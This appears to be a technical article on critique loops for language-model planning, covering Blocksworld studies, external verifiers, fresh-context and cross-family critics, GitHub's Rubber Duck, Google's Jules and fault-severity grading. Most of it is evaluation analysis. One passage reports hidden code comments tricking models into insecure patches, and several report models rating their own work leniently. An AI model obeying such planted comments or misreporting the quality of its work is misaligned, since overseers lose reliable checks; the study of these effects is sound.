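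False alarms also matter in very small models. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* describes a 2025 study of transformers, the type of network behind language models, with as few as a million parameters. Reflection improved the models' reasoning as long as they rarely rejected correct steps.

Stechly and colleagues argue that most of the benefit of such loops comes from having enough guesses and a reliable verifier. The last column supports this for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, where repeating the prompt did as well as giving feedback. It fits Blocksworld less well, where naming the first error brought GPT-4 to 87%, compared with 68% for repeating the prompt, so the content of the feedback probably helped.

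They also tried telling the critic to reason step by step before judging. In Blocksworld, this cut false acceptance from 19% to 8% but raised false alarms from 15% to 24%. The complete loop did no better, producing 53 correct plans compared with 55 before the change. In the Game of 24, where GPT-4 could check an answer with a short calculation, the same change raised the loop's score from 3% to 32% but required 17 times as many output tokens, the word fragments that models generate.

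### The case for an external verifier

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* against a common reason for expecting self-critique to work, which is that checking an answer tends to be easier than finding one. A program can check a graph colouring, for example, by looking at each link once. They say this reasoning comes from the theory of algorithms and doesn't apply to language models, which retrieve something that approximately fits the prompt and take the same time to produce each token however hard the question is. They see no reason to expect a model's critiques to be right unless its training included corrections as well as correct answers.

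In one proposed design, a language model generates plans and external critics test them. "Hard" critics check correctness, including the order of causes and effects, timing, resources and whether code passes unit tests (small programs that each test one piece of code). These critics must be programs or simulators, and a plan goes ahead only if it passes all of them. "Soft" critics evaluate style and preferences, and a language model can serve as one. A model can also help write the hard critics or list the ones a task needs, with a person checking the result.

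With VAL as the hard critic, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of Logistics problems, which involve delivering packages by truck and plane. Kambhampati and colleagues also tried the method on travel planning, where the best earlier approach with GPT-3.5 Turbo had solved 0.7% of the tasks. Automated critics for constraints such as the budget raised that rate about sixfold, but most tasks remained unsolved.

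The coding system ExecuGraph has a similar division of labour. *ExecuGraph* (2026) describes an early version in which a confident but mistaken model reviewer blocked correct code. The developers then made the reviewer's comments advisory and let test results decide.

The practical advice is sound wherever exact rules exist. The stronger claim, that language models can't verify plans at all, goes beyond the evidence. GPT-4 rejected about four in five of the flawed Blocksworld plans in the 500-plan test, which makes it unreliable but far from useless. The argument about time per token is also weaker when a model can write out its reasoning, because it can then use more tokens on a harder problem. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that this changes the nature of the prompt, which may be true, but someone building a critique loop is free to change the prompt.

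### Gemini with a checking procedure

Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, did just that. Their loop resembles the 2023 one, with the same model planning, critiquing and revising for up to ten rounds. But the problems were in PDDL, and the planning prompt normally had 16 solved examples instead of one. The critic's prompt contained the rules of the puzzle and three instructions for each action:

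1. Find the action's preconditions in the rules.
2. Verify whether they are met.
3. Apply the action and write out the resulting state.

The critic had to do this for every action before giving a verdict. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Correct final plans (%) | No critique | Self-critique | External verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
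| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics Hard | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
| Mini-Grid Hard | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |

On the smaller Blocksworld problems, Gemini's self-critique achieved 86% of the improvement that the external verifier brought, compared with 31% for GPT-4 in 2023. Running the critic five times on each plan and taking the majority verdict raised Gemini's score further, from 85.5% to 89.3%.

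The gains were smaller elsewhere. On the hard version of Mini-Grid, a puzzle in which a robot has to find its way through rooms with keys, the gain of 3.8 points was within the margin of error. In Mystery Blocksworld, Gemini scored only 37.3% even with the external verifier, so the main limit was its ability to produce a correct plan.

Self-critique also helped other models, though not in every domain. On the smaller Blocksworld problems, it raised GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, improved modestly in Logistics and not at all in Blocksworld.

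Gemini's most common mistake as a critic was still accepting incorrect plans. It very rarely rejected correct ones, which may be why ten rounds of critique did so little harm to its correct plans.

#### What happens without the instructions

Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the critic's prompt, one after another, and tested each version on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks. Before any critique, 55% to 56% of the plans were correct.

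| What the critic's prompt contained | Correct after ten rounds (%) | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, three-part procedure, order to verify each action | 79.5 | 6.1 |
| Procedure and order to verify each action | 74.4 | 5.8 |
| Order to verify each action | 64.0 | 4.1 |
| Only a request to evaluate the plan carefully, with step-by-step reasoning | 57.5 | 3.4 |

With the shortest prompt, self-critique improved the first plans by just 1.4 points. Nearly all the benefit disappeared, even though the model and the loop were the same. That prompt also lacks the rules and the procedure, so the full drop from 79.5% to 57.5% can't be attributed to one sentence. The result still matters to anyone whose plan critic has a prompt like "review this plan carefully".

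This may be because, with less guidance, the critic accepted plans sooner, including many flawed ones. Each round takes two calls, one to plan and one to critique, so the call counts imply about three rounds per problem with the longest prompt and fewer than two with the shortest.

Removing the rules lowered the score by only five points. Blocksworld is a famous puzzle, so Gemini had probably learned the rules in training, and the actions' names strongly suggest them. A critic judging a plan for a company's private software lacks these advantages, so leaving out the rules would probably lower its score more.

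### Why the experiments disagree

In the most useful comparison, Bohnet and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on prompts from the earlier experiments, with one solved example. They varied the notation and whether the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Notation | Step-by-step reasoning | No critique (%) | Self-critique (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | No | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| English | Yes | 20.3 | 29.7 |
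| PDDL | No | 40.3 | 47.3 |
| PDDL | Yes | 39.2 | 65.0 |

The same model on the same problems gained between almost nothing and 26 points. Step-by-step reasoning helped in both English and PDDL, but much more in PDDL. PDDL leaves less to interpret than an English description, so the critic can copy each precondition from the rules and compare it with an equally explicit list of facts.

Solved examples seem to help the planner more than the critic. With PDDL, about 40% of Gemini's first plans were correct when it was given one example, and about 50% when it was given 16. Giving the critic eight examples of good verification instead of none changed the final score by only 0.2 points.

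Whether self-critique helps also depends on the model. In the experiment by Stechly and colleagues, step-by-step checking did not help GPT-4's Blocksworld loop, and Gemma 2 did not improve in Blocksworld even with the newer method. A critic apparently needs a precise procedure and enough ability to follow it without losing track of the state.

The two groups agree on more than their conclusions suggest. An external verifier beat a single round of self-critique in every set that both groups tested, and false acceptance remained a problem for Gemini. However, the newer results contradict the idea that self-critique needs outside help to bring a large improvement.

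### Newer models and less formal plans

Both groups used models that are now at least two years old. More recent studies cover parts of the question, but none uses a current reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering) to repeat the basic comparison of no critique, self-critique and an external verifier. Such a model already does some checking while it writes the plan. The existing results don't show whether a separate critique would therefore find less to correct or would be more accurate.

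*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in design, but it deliberately uses four older models without this training, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models read each task in English, and their plans were checked for validity against a hidden PDDL version. In one method, the model critiqued its own complete plan for up to three rounds, which changed its score by between −5 and +5 points, depending on the model. This result is little evidence of whether a model can judge a plan's logic, because the critic was allowed to report only mechanical faults such as unknown names and bad formatting.

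In a second method, which did test logic, the model chose one action at a time, and a separate call to the same model, the critic, reviewed each action before it took effect. The critic never improved the success rate. GPT-4o solved 40% of the solvable tasks without the critic and 35% with it. An impossible action ended 67% of the runs without the critic and 66% of those with it, while the share that ran out of turns rose from 0.6% to 15%. The critic saw only the history of the run and could not look up the current state. The experiment had only 40 solvable tasks, so it could have missed a moderate benefit, though these figures give little sign of one.

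The best evidence on reasoning models comes from household tasks. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues had models critique and revise action sequences such as picking up a plate and placing it on the table. When one model did both jobs, Gemini 2.5 found 89% of the faults, and 99% of the actions it flagged were wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini found 88% of the faults, and 90% of its flags were correct. DeepSeek-R1 raised no false alarms but missed about a third of the faults.

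These are good results for informal plans without written preconditions. But the sequences came from people operating a simulated robot, so the study did not test whether a model can find its own mistakes. Many of the faults were also fairly obvious, such as picking up a remote control during a cooking task.

#### Travel plans

Travel planning is closer to everyday work, with a budget, opening times and preferences that can conflict. In *TravelEval*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models and four reasoning strategies, including reflection, and found that the more elaborate strategies did not consistently improve results.

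One reason may be that a model can notice a problem and still fail to fix it. *Trip+* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro responded in the right way 90% of the time when changed circumstances required an update to the itinerary, but often made the wrong revision. It also began to lose earlier requirements as a user added new ones over several turns. In a critique loop, these would be failures of the planner, and a better critic would catch them more often but not fix them.

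A model also has difficulty judging the facts in its plans. *VeriTrip* (2026) describes failures in which travel-planning agents put plausible but unverified details into the final plan when they should have searched again. A second critique of the itinerary can't reveal that a hotel costs more than the plan lists unless the critic has access to the actual price.

#### Formal checks and software

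A model can also translate a plan into a formal description for a program to check. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) reports that GPT-5 judged 96% of plans correctly this way, compared with about 52% for GPT-4o. The weak point is the translation, because the program can approve a description that doesn't match the plan. Some of GPT-5's descriptions passed the check without fully capturing what the plan was meant to do.

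For software, there is more evidence about getting help with a plan than about self-critique. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) interrupts a coding agent just before it first edits the source code. A separate model call reads everything the agent has found so far and writes one repair plan, and the agent continues with that plan. With GPT-5.6 Sol writing the plan for Qwen3-coder, this improved the resolution rate on a benchmark of real software issues by 16.8%. The result suggests that a plan improves when the model writing it can see the code and the test output. It doesn't show that Qwen3-coder could have found its own mistakes, because GPT-5.6 Sol is from a different model family and wrote a new plan instead of critiquing an old one.

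The published results for Jules's planning critic and ADP-MA, which are closer to a two-level loop, offer little direct evidence for self-critique.

### From blocks to software plans

Software plans rarely have rules like Blocksworld's. A phase such as "add password reset" doesn't list what must be true before it starts, and two engineers could disagree about whether it is complete. It is therefore risky to apply the Gemini results to plan critics in general. They apply better to the expansion critic, because a good expansion states some of its preconditions and effects.

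In ADP-MA's schema contracts, the columns a step needs work like preconditions and the columns it delivers work like effects. The missing status column in the revenue example is the same kind of fault as trying to pick up block B while C is on top of it. The procedure that worked for Gemini can be adapted to such steps:

```
For each step, in order:
1. List everything the step needs, including files, columns,
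   settings and permissions.
2. Check that each item is available, and name the earlier step
   or original input that provides it.
3. Write down what is available after the step.
Do not skip any step. Give the verdict only at the end.
```

The best evidence for self-critique comes from problems that a program can check perfectly, but in an expansion, a model critic is most useful for finding preconditions that the planner forgot to declare. The critic has to work these out for itself, and the Blocksworld experiments hardly tested that ability.

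The plan critic's work is less like the tasks in these experiments. Its hardest job is to notice a missing phase, which is similar to noticing that a plan doesn't reach its goal, and that fault was rare in the puzzles. In the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, 89% of the failed complete plans contained an impossible action, and most of the others could run but missed the goal. A critic could therefore greatly improve its score on the puzzles just by getting better at checking preconditions.

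The few results on missed goals are mixed. Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 plans in which every action was possible but the goal was not reached. It rejected 98, yet correctly identified what was missing in only 12. The goal in Blocksworld is also a short list of facts to compare with the final state, whereas the critic in the revenue task first has to understand that "net" requires removing the refunds. A model that overlooked this while planning could easily overlook it again. Li and colleagues' detector can extract the requirements before the plan exists, which gives the critic a list closer to the one in Blocksworld.

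Kambhampati and colleagues describe a related problem with abstract plans, such as a plan for a wedding. These can look complete because nobody tries to execute them as written, and the conflicts appear only when someone works out the details. The plan critic also reviews a software plan before its details are worked out. The expansion critic may catch some of the faults it misses, but this helps only if the system can then go back and change the plan.

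Some tasks are impossible, such as reporting revenue by region when none of the tables contains a region. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten impossible tasks in their benchmark. With the same-model critic in place, none of the four models identified any of them as impossible. A plan critic should therefore be able to report that a task is impossible with the available inputs, and the loop should stop when it does. Otherwise, the planner will keep revising until the critic approves a plan or the rounds run out.

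## Choosing who does the critique

In most of the Blocksworld experiments, the critic was the planning model, called again with a different prompt. Critiques can also come from several calls to that model, a model from another developer, or a person. The designer must also decide whether the critic sees the conversation that produced the plan.

| Critic | How it could help | Extra cost | Errors it probably shares with the planner |
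|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | It has the request and the reasons behind the plan | One call, made cheaper by reusing earlier computation | Gaps in knowledge, misreadings, leniency towards what it just wrote |
| Same model, new conversation | It reads the plan as if someone else had written it | One call, plus the tokens for the task and its background | Gaps in knowledge, many misreadings |
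| Several votes from one model | Chance slips get outvoted | One call per vote | Every mistake it makes consistently |
| Model from another family | Its training differs, so it may know what the planner doesn't | One call, often to a second provider | Misconceptions common to most models |
| Human | The user knows what they want | The user's attention, and a wait | Assumptions hidden in the wording of the request |

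### The same conversation or a new one

The simplest critique is a follow-up message asking the model what is wrong with the plan it just wrote. Models tend to be lenient when asked this way. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software issues and rate how likely the patches were to be correct. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked.

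GPT-5 separated its working patches from its failing ones almost perfectly when it rated them in a new conversation. Its AUROC was 0.99, meaning that a random working patch would get a higher rating than a random failing one about 99% of the time. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 was asked for the rating in a follow-up question, and to 0.89 when it wrote the patch and the rating in a single reply. In these two formats, it rated patches more leniently, especially the failing ones. In another test, comments hidden in the code had tricked models into writing insecure patches, and reviewing such a patch in the same conversation made models five times as likely to approve it.

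The problem apparently arises only when a model has produced the work itself and then sees it again in its own turn. Knowing who wrote the patch was not the main cause. In a new conversation, average ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even if the conversation made them look like its own earlier replies. More reasoning did not reliably help. Khullar and colleagues conclude that moving the work to a new conversation avoids most of the problem. They tested patches and single actions rather than plans, but the fix is easy enough to adopt anyway.

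Other evidence for a fresh context is weaker. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 documents by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), then had the same model review them. Reviews in a new conversation had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% in the original conversation, a difference that could easily be chance. F1 combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that matched a planted error. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the new conversation, but Song later excluded one run because its records might not have been raw model output.

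A second review in the original conversation, with the first one still visible, scored 21.7%, significantly below a review in a new conversation. A critique loop should therefore probably start a new conversation for the critic in every round. The experiment can't show whether a new conversation helps a model see the kind of mistake it tends to make itself, because the model hadn't made the mistakes it was reviewing.

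### What a fresh critic needs to read

A critic in a new conversation doesn't automatically know what the user and the planner agreed. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) measured how much this matters. In Google's Elephant-Goldfish Model, one agent (the elephant) drafts a software design over a long conversation, and new agents (the goldfish) review it without seeing that conversation.

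Farrag took 47 public design documents, planted nine defects in each and supplied a scripted drafting conversation for each one. In one conversation, the user had agreed that pending chat commands would expire after 60 seconds, but the document specified five minutes, so a reader could understand the document perfectly and still approve the wrong design.

The same Opus model reviewed each document three times with the conversation and three times without it, always in a new session:

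| Planted defect | Found from the document alone (%) | Found with the conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed decision is missing | 62.4 | 94.8 |
| A requirement contradicts the conversation | 0.2 | 98.3 |
| The document is wrong or inconsistent on its own terms | 88.4 | 87.5 |

The 0.2% is a result of the study's design, because Farrag discarded any contradiction that a trial reviewer could spot without the conversation. The result for missing decisions is more useful, because they resemble the missing phases a plan critic has to notice. Access to the conversation raised detection by about 32 points and barely lowered it for the faults that both reviewers could see.

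The prompt even presented the conversation as the reviewer's own earlier exchange. This did no visible harm, although one might expect it to make the reviewer lenient. The result fits the finding by Khullar and colleagues that stated authorship matters little. A critic can apparently use the history without becoming biased, provided that it reads the history in a new session and didn't write the document in that session.

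These conversations were tidier than real ones. Each stated every agreement once and never reversed it, and most were only about 2,000 words long. When 15 conversations were lengthened to around 10,000 words, the reviewer still found 92% of the missing decisions. A plan critic could instead receive a short list of the user's decisions, which would take less time to read, but Farrag did not test whether the list would preserve them accurately.

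### Several votes from one model

Voting helps only with mistakes that vary from one call to the next. Suppose a critic passes 20% of flawed plans. If each verdict is an independent draw, a majority vote of five critics will pass about 6%. But if the 20% are plans whose faults the model can never detect, all five critics will pass them and the rate will stay at 20%.

Real critics fall somewhere in between. Five votes raised Gemini's Blocksworld score by about four points, so some of its errors there were slips. Farrag's results are closer to the pessimistic case. Of 141 missing decisions, the reviewer without the conversation found 79 in all three runs, 43 in none, and the other 19 in only some runs. In 140 comparisons where two of its runs had missed a decision, the third run found it 11 times, while a reviewer with the conversation found it 121 times.

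A system can also combine the critics' findings instead of counting votes, as ADP-MA's dual-judge mode does. This keeps every defect that at least one critic notices, but also every false alarm. When Farrag pooled three reviews of the document alone, the share of all planted defects found rose from 50.4% to 54.4%, while the number of findings to read grew from about 23 to 69. A third of the defects were almost impossible to detect without the conversation, so these reviews could not have found much more than two thirds of the total.

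Giving the calls different roles didn't help either. Google's workflow has five review stages, including a comprehension test and a technical critique, and merges them into one report. When run on Opus with only the document, it found 44.9% of the defects and took five times as long as a single review. The workflow also supports access to the code and a person to resolve the findings. The evaluation included neither, so it is weak evidence of how the workflow performs at its best. It still suggests trying one well-informed critic before using several with different roles.

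### A model from another family

The two reasons developers usually give for taking the critic from another model family are less reliable than one might hope. Developers expect a model to favour its own work and models with different training to make different mistakes.

#### Preference for its own work

Even in a new conversation, a model may favor a plan because it resembles one the model would write. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own staff's work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that models in the November 2026 round, which included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, preferred their own output to better human work.

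Models may still favor their own output as they become more capable. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this self-preference and sometimes made it worse. Self-preference matters most when a system drafts several plans and a model picks one. A plan critic normally looks for faults in a single plan, and a model can be harsh in that role.

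Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, provides an example. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems, a reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and Gemini revised the rejected ones once. Each reviewer saw the same first answers:

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) | Final accuracy (%) | Tokens per problem |
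|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 | 668 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (self-critique) | 85 | 35 | 58 | 2,207 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56 | 2 | 64 | 3,511 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0 | 52 | 1,353 |

Gemini was a strict critic of its own answers. It rejected more of the wrong ones than gpt-oss-20b did, but also over a third of the correct ones. Only the gain with gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant, but the six-point difference between that gain and the one from self-critique could be chance. Tanveer also counted unreadable reviews as acceptances. Because 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and none of Gemini's were, this lowered gpt-oss-20b's rejection rates for both wrong and correct answers.

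Which critic is better would depend on the job. If a flawed plan could delete a customer's data, a critic that catches 85% of faults may be worth its many false alarms.

#### Shared mistakes

Models from different families also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), cited in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (discussed below), analyzed more than 350 models. When two models both missed a question on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models with shared characteristics made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models. A critic from a second family may therefore be less independent as models improve.

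*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. Models that missed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) ran a small test with GPT-4.1 and three Claude models. On six of 46 science questions, all four models were wrong, and the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 and Claude shared tended to be confident ones.

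Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the problem for plan critics, since every model sees the same tempting wrong answer. But they show that approval from a critic from a second model family is weaker evidence than approval from an independent expert. If most models overlook the refunds in "net revenue", the critic may overlook them too.

#### Direct tests of cross-family review

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, reusing the 30 pieces by Claude Opus 4.6 with their 150 planted errors. GPT-5.4's score was not significantly different from that of Opus reviewing in a new conversation, but the two models found different errors. Of all the errors that either model found, 41% were found by both, compared with 52% for two separate reviews by Opus.

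When a system can run two reviews, using models from different families can help. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit could come mainly from GPT-5.4 being good at finding these errors and little from its different training.

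Capability should come before family when choosing a critic, because a weak critic from another family adds too little to justify the extra compute. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer in Song's comparison, did no better than Opus reviewing its own work. In Tanveer's experiment, using Llama-3.1-8B as the critic doubled the number of tokens but changed none of the 100 final answers. That model could solve almost none of the problems itself.

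In a two-level loop, the plan critic seems the better place to use a model from a second family. A job has one plan but an expansion for every phase, so using a separate model to critique expansions takes more calls. Programs can also check much of an expansion, whereas critiquing the plan depends on understanding the request. No study in this area has compared the two placements.

### Rubber Duck

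GitHub's Rubber Duck is the best-documented product that uses a critic from a second model family. When GitHub introduced it as an experiment in April 2026, GPT-5.4 critiqued work done by Claude models. In May, GitHub added a Claude critic for sessions run by GPT models and upgraded the critic for Claude sessions to GPT-5.5. Rubber Duck became generally available in June, when GitHub (2026) also described a command for requesting a critique directly.

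According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, Copilot picks a contrasting critic each time it asks for a review, so the critic changes if the user switches models during the session. If no suitable critic is available, there is no review. The critic can read the code but can't edit files or run commands that change anything. It ignores style, formatting and naming.

Besides the planned reviews of plans, code and tests, Copilot can call its critic, Rubber Duck, when it gets stuck in a loop or keeps failing. It typically skips the review for small, well-understood changes. The main agent decides what to do with Rubber Duck's feedback. In ADP-MA, by contrast, a MAJOR fault keeps forcing revisions until the loop reaches one of its other exits.

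A critic that reads the code can check a proposal against it. In NodeBB, a forum program, Rubber Duck found three files that still read a stored value that the new code no longer wrote. The change would have broken email confirmation without producing an error. A critic that saw only the text of a plan would have had little chance of finding this problem.

#### What the 74.7% leaves out

GitHub tested Rubber Duck on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult problems from real software projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as critic closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 alone. The figure is a ratio:

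```
(Sonnet with critic − Sonnet alone) / (Opus alone − Sonnet alone) = 0.747
```

GitHub's post doesn't give any of the three scores. The critic added about three solved problems per hundred if Opus solves four more than Sonnet, and about 15 if Opus solves 20 more. If the gap is small, a few lucky runs could also change the percentage a great deal, and the post gives no margin of error.

On problems that span at least three files and would normally take more than 70 steps, Sonnet scored 3.8% higher with the critic, and on the hardest problems across three trials, 4.8% higher. These could be percentage points or relative increases. If Sonnet alone solved 40% of the long problems, for example, its score with the critic could be 43.8% or 41.5%. The post doesn't say how many problems were in either group.

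The larger problem is that GitHub tested Sonnet with GPT-5.4, a critic from another model family, only against Sonnet with no critic, so several effects could have contributed to the gain. Any second review might have helped, even one by another copy of Sonnet. GPT-5.4 might be better than Sonnet at these problems. Or, as GitHub explains it, GPT-5.4's different training might have helped it catch errors that Sonnet tends to miss.

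A few more runs on the same problems could separate these explanations. Pairing Sonnet with a fresh Sonnet critic would show how much a second look helps, and pairing it with an Opus critic would show how much a stronger critic from the same family adds. Running GPT-5.4 alone would show whether it would have been a better choice than Sonnet to do the work. Running Opus with a critic would also be useful, since many users care more about whether Rubber Duck helps the best model than whether it helps a cheaper one.

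GitHub published no new scores with the May extension or the June release. In its documentation, GitHub states that most non-trivial tasks that fail have problems a critique could have caught at the planning stage, but gives no data for this. It also acknowledges that each critique adds latency and model usage. The published figures don't show whether Sonnet with GPT-5.4 costs less than Opus.

### Jules and plans that nobody approves

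Google's Planning Critic for Jules is closer to the first level of a two-level loop, because it deals only with plans. Google describes it as a secondary agent that critiques and refines each plan, which makes planning take slightly longer.

The reported 9.5% cut in task failures could be a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points. If 20% of tasks failed before, the first would leave 18.1% failing and the second 10.5%. Google doesn't give the original failure rate, the number of tasks or its definition of a failure. It also doesn't say whether it ran the two versions side by side. If it compared failure rates before and after the launch, a new model or an easier mix of tasks could account for some of the change.

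Google doesn't name the critic's model either, so the result can't help anyone choose between self-critique and a critic from another model family. Google also doesn't say what the critic reads, how many rounds it gets, or what happens to a plan it can't repair. The figure is encouraging for plan review in general because it comes from a working product, but it is too vague to use as an estimate of what another system would gain.

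### Human approval of plans

A model critic is useful even for plans that the user will review, because the two are good at different things. The model can compare a plan against 50 files in a minute, whereas the user can say what "net revenue" was supposed to mean.

With Google's *Interactive Plan* (2025), Jules can also refine its plan with the user before it starts, after reading the code and asking clarifying questions. This should be more useful than having the user approve a finished plan, but Google gives no measurements of the effect.

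A human reviewer can share a model's assumptions even without sharing its training. Someone who asked for net revenue may well approve a plan with the step "sum the order amounts into net revenue" because it repeats their own words. People also skim long plans. When approval takes one click and most plans are fine, users will probably stop reading closely.

Passing all of a model's findings on to the user would make this worse. In Farrag's experiment, a single review of one document produced about 23 findings, and 18 of them matched none of the planted defects. Some of those 18 may have been real problems, but the user would have to read them all to find out. The planner can deal with most findings itself and leave the user only the questions it can't answer from the request and the data.

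For the revenue task, an approval screen could put those questions above the plan:

```
Refunded orders will be left out. Is that right?
How should a partly refunded order count?
Some customers have no region. Leave them out, or list
them as "unknown"?
```

A user can answer these questions without knowing anything about joins. Waiting for human approval is most worthwhile when a mistake would be hard to undo, as with a payment or a change to a live database. For a report that takes two minutes to rerun, the user can check the result instead.

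## Grading faults and choosing the exit threshold

A critic can report far more faults than are worth fixing, as Farrag's reviewers did, so a critique loop needs a way to decide which ones require a revision. The critic gives each fault a severity, and the exit threshold is the highest severity that may remain in an accepted plan.

### Grades that lead to an action

A grade is useful only if it changes what happens next. ADP-MA has four grades but only two outcomes, so its critic has to choose between MAJOR and CRITICAL even though both send the plan back.

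All four grades become useful if each one describes what would happen if the fault stayed in the plan, and each leads to a different action:

| Grade | If the fault stays in the plan | Action |
|---|---|---|
| CRITICAL | The job can't succeed with the available inputs, or running the plan would do damage that nobody can undo | Stop and ask the user |
| MAJOR | The result would be wrong or incomplete | Revise the plan |
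| MINOR | The result would be right, but with needless work or code that is harder to maintain | Accept the plan and pass the note on |
| NONE | The user would notice nothing | Leave it out of the critique |

With these definitions, a critic that grades a fault MAJOR has to name the wrong result it would cause, and someone else can check whether that result would follow. Words like "serious" and "significant" are a poor substitute because a critic can apply them to almost anything.

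### The grades at GitHub and GSD

GitHub defines three grades for the issues Rubber Duck raises. A blocking issue must be fixed for the work to succeed. A non-blocking issue lowers the quality of the work without preventing success, and a suggestion is a lower-priority improvement that still has a real effect on the outcome. The distinction between the last two is unclear, but this matters little because Copilot's main agent decides what to do with all the feedback. Rubber Duck also states the impact of each issue, which the main agent can use to check the grade.

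GitHub also lists matters that Rubber Duck should not report at all, including style, formatting, naming, grammar in comments, minor refactoring, and best practices that don't prevent an actual problem. A plan critic could have a similar list that includes the wording of a phase or the choice between two orders that give the same result. Without one, the critic has to grade each of these preferences, and some of the grades will be too high.

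GSD's definitions are close to GitHub's. In *gsd-plan-checker*, the instructions for GSD's critic, a BLOCKER is a fault that will keep the work from reaching its goal unless the planner fixes it before execution. A WARNING is a fault that lowers quality or maintainability but lets execution proceed. The instructions later add a third grade, "info", for suggestions.

The main difference is that GSD sets the grade of many faults in advance. A requirement that no task covers is always a BLOCKER, and so is a circular dependency. Putting work in the wrong part of an application is normally a WARNING, but a BLOCKER if the work is security-sensitive, such as checking login tokens in the user's browser instead of on the server. Two plans that might handle the same data in conflicting ways get a WARNING, or a BLOCKER if one definitely removes something the other needs and nobody keeps a copy.

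These rules fit the definitions, but some of GSD's examples don't. A plan with five tasks and 12 files appears twice in the file, once as a WARNING and once as a BLOCKER. Another example gives only a WARNING to a chat component that no task connects to the server, although a chat that can't send messages would surely miss its goal. A critic that learns from such examples could grade the same fault either way, so whoever writes the prompt should check every example against the definitions. The exit threshold is also unclear, because the definition of a WARNING allows execution to proceed, but the critic's final step requires revision of any plan with a WARNING.

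### Grading the revenue findings

With the four definitions above, the findings on the revenue task get these grades:

| Finding | Consequence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| P1: no phase removes refunded orders | Revenue for the North region in March is 230 instead of 180 | MAJOR |
| P2: the plan adds a chart | The revenue figures are right, and the user gets a chart nobody asked for | MINOR |
| P3: the plan sums before it joins | The totals are the same | NONE |
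| E1: step 1.1 drops the status column | Step 2.1 can't tell which orders were refunded | MAJOR |

Under ADP-MA's fixed rule for scope, P2 would be CRITICAL. A plan whose only fault was the chart would then need another revision, which could damage the sound phases for very little benefit. But if phase 4 emailed the chart to every customer, CRITICAL would be the right grade, since nobody can take those emails back. The harm depends on what the extra phase does, so a single grade for all scope faults doesn't work well.

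E1 is a closer call than P1. The missing column would probably stop the code with an error, and agents often recover from errors like that. P1 would produce a believable table with the wrong numbers and no error. E1 still deserves a MAJOR, partly because the fix is small and partly because an agent might get past the error by leaving out the refund filter.

### Why one severe fault should decide

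A plan's overall severity should be that of its worst fault, because an average can hide a serious one. Suppose a critic gave the first revenue draft 20 out of 100 for coverage, 70 for scope, 100 for order and 90 for having no needless phases. The average across these four plan checks is 70, so the draft would pass with a threshold of 60, and the company would still count refunded orders as revenue.

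Adding up weighted faults causes a similar problem. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) rates translations with a standard formula that counts a major error as 5, a minor one as 1 and a punctuation error as 0.1. This is reasonable for comparing translations, but in a plan it would make five minor faults as bad as a missing refund filter.

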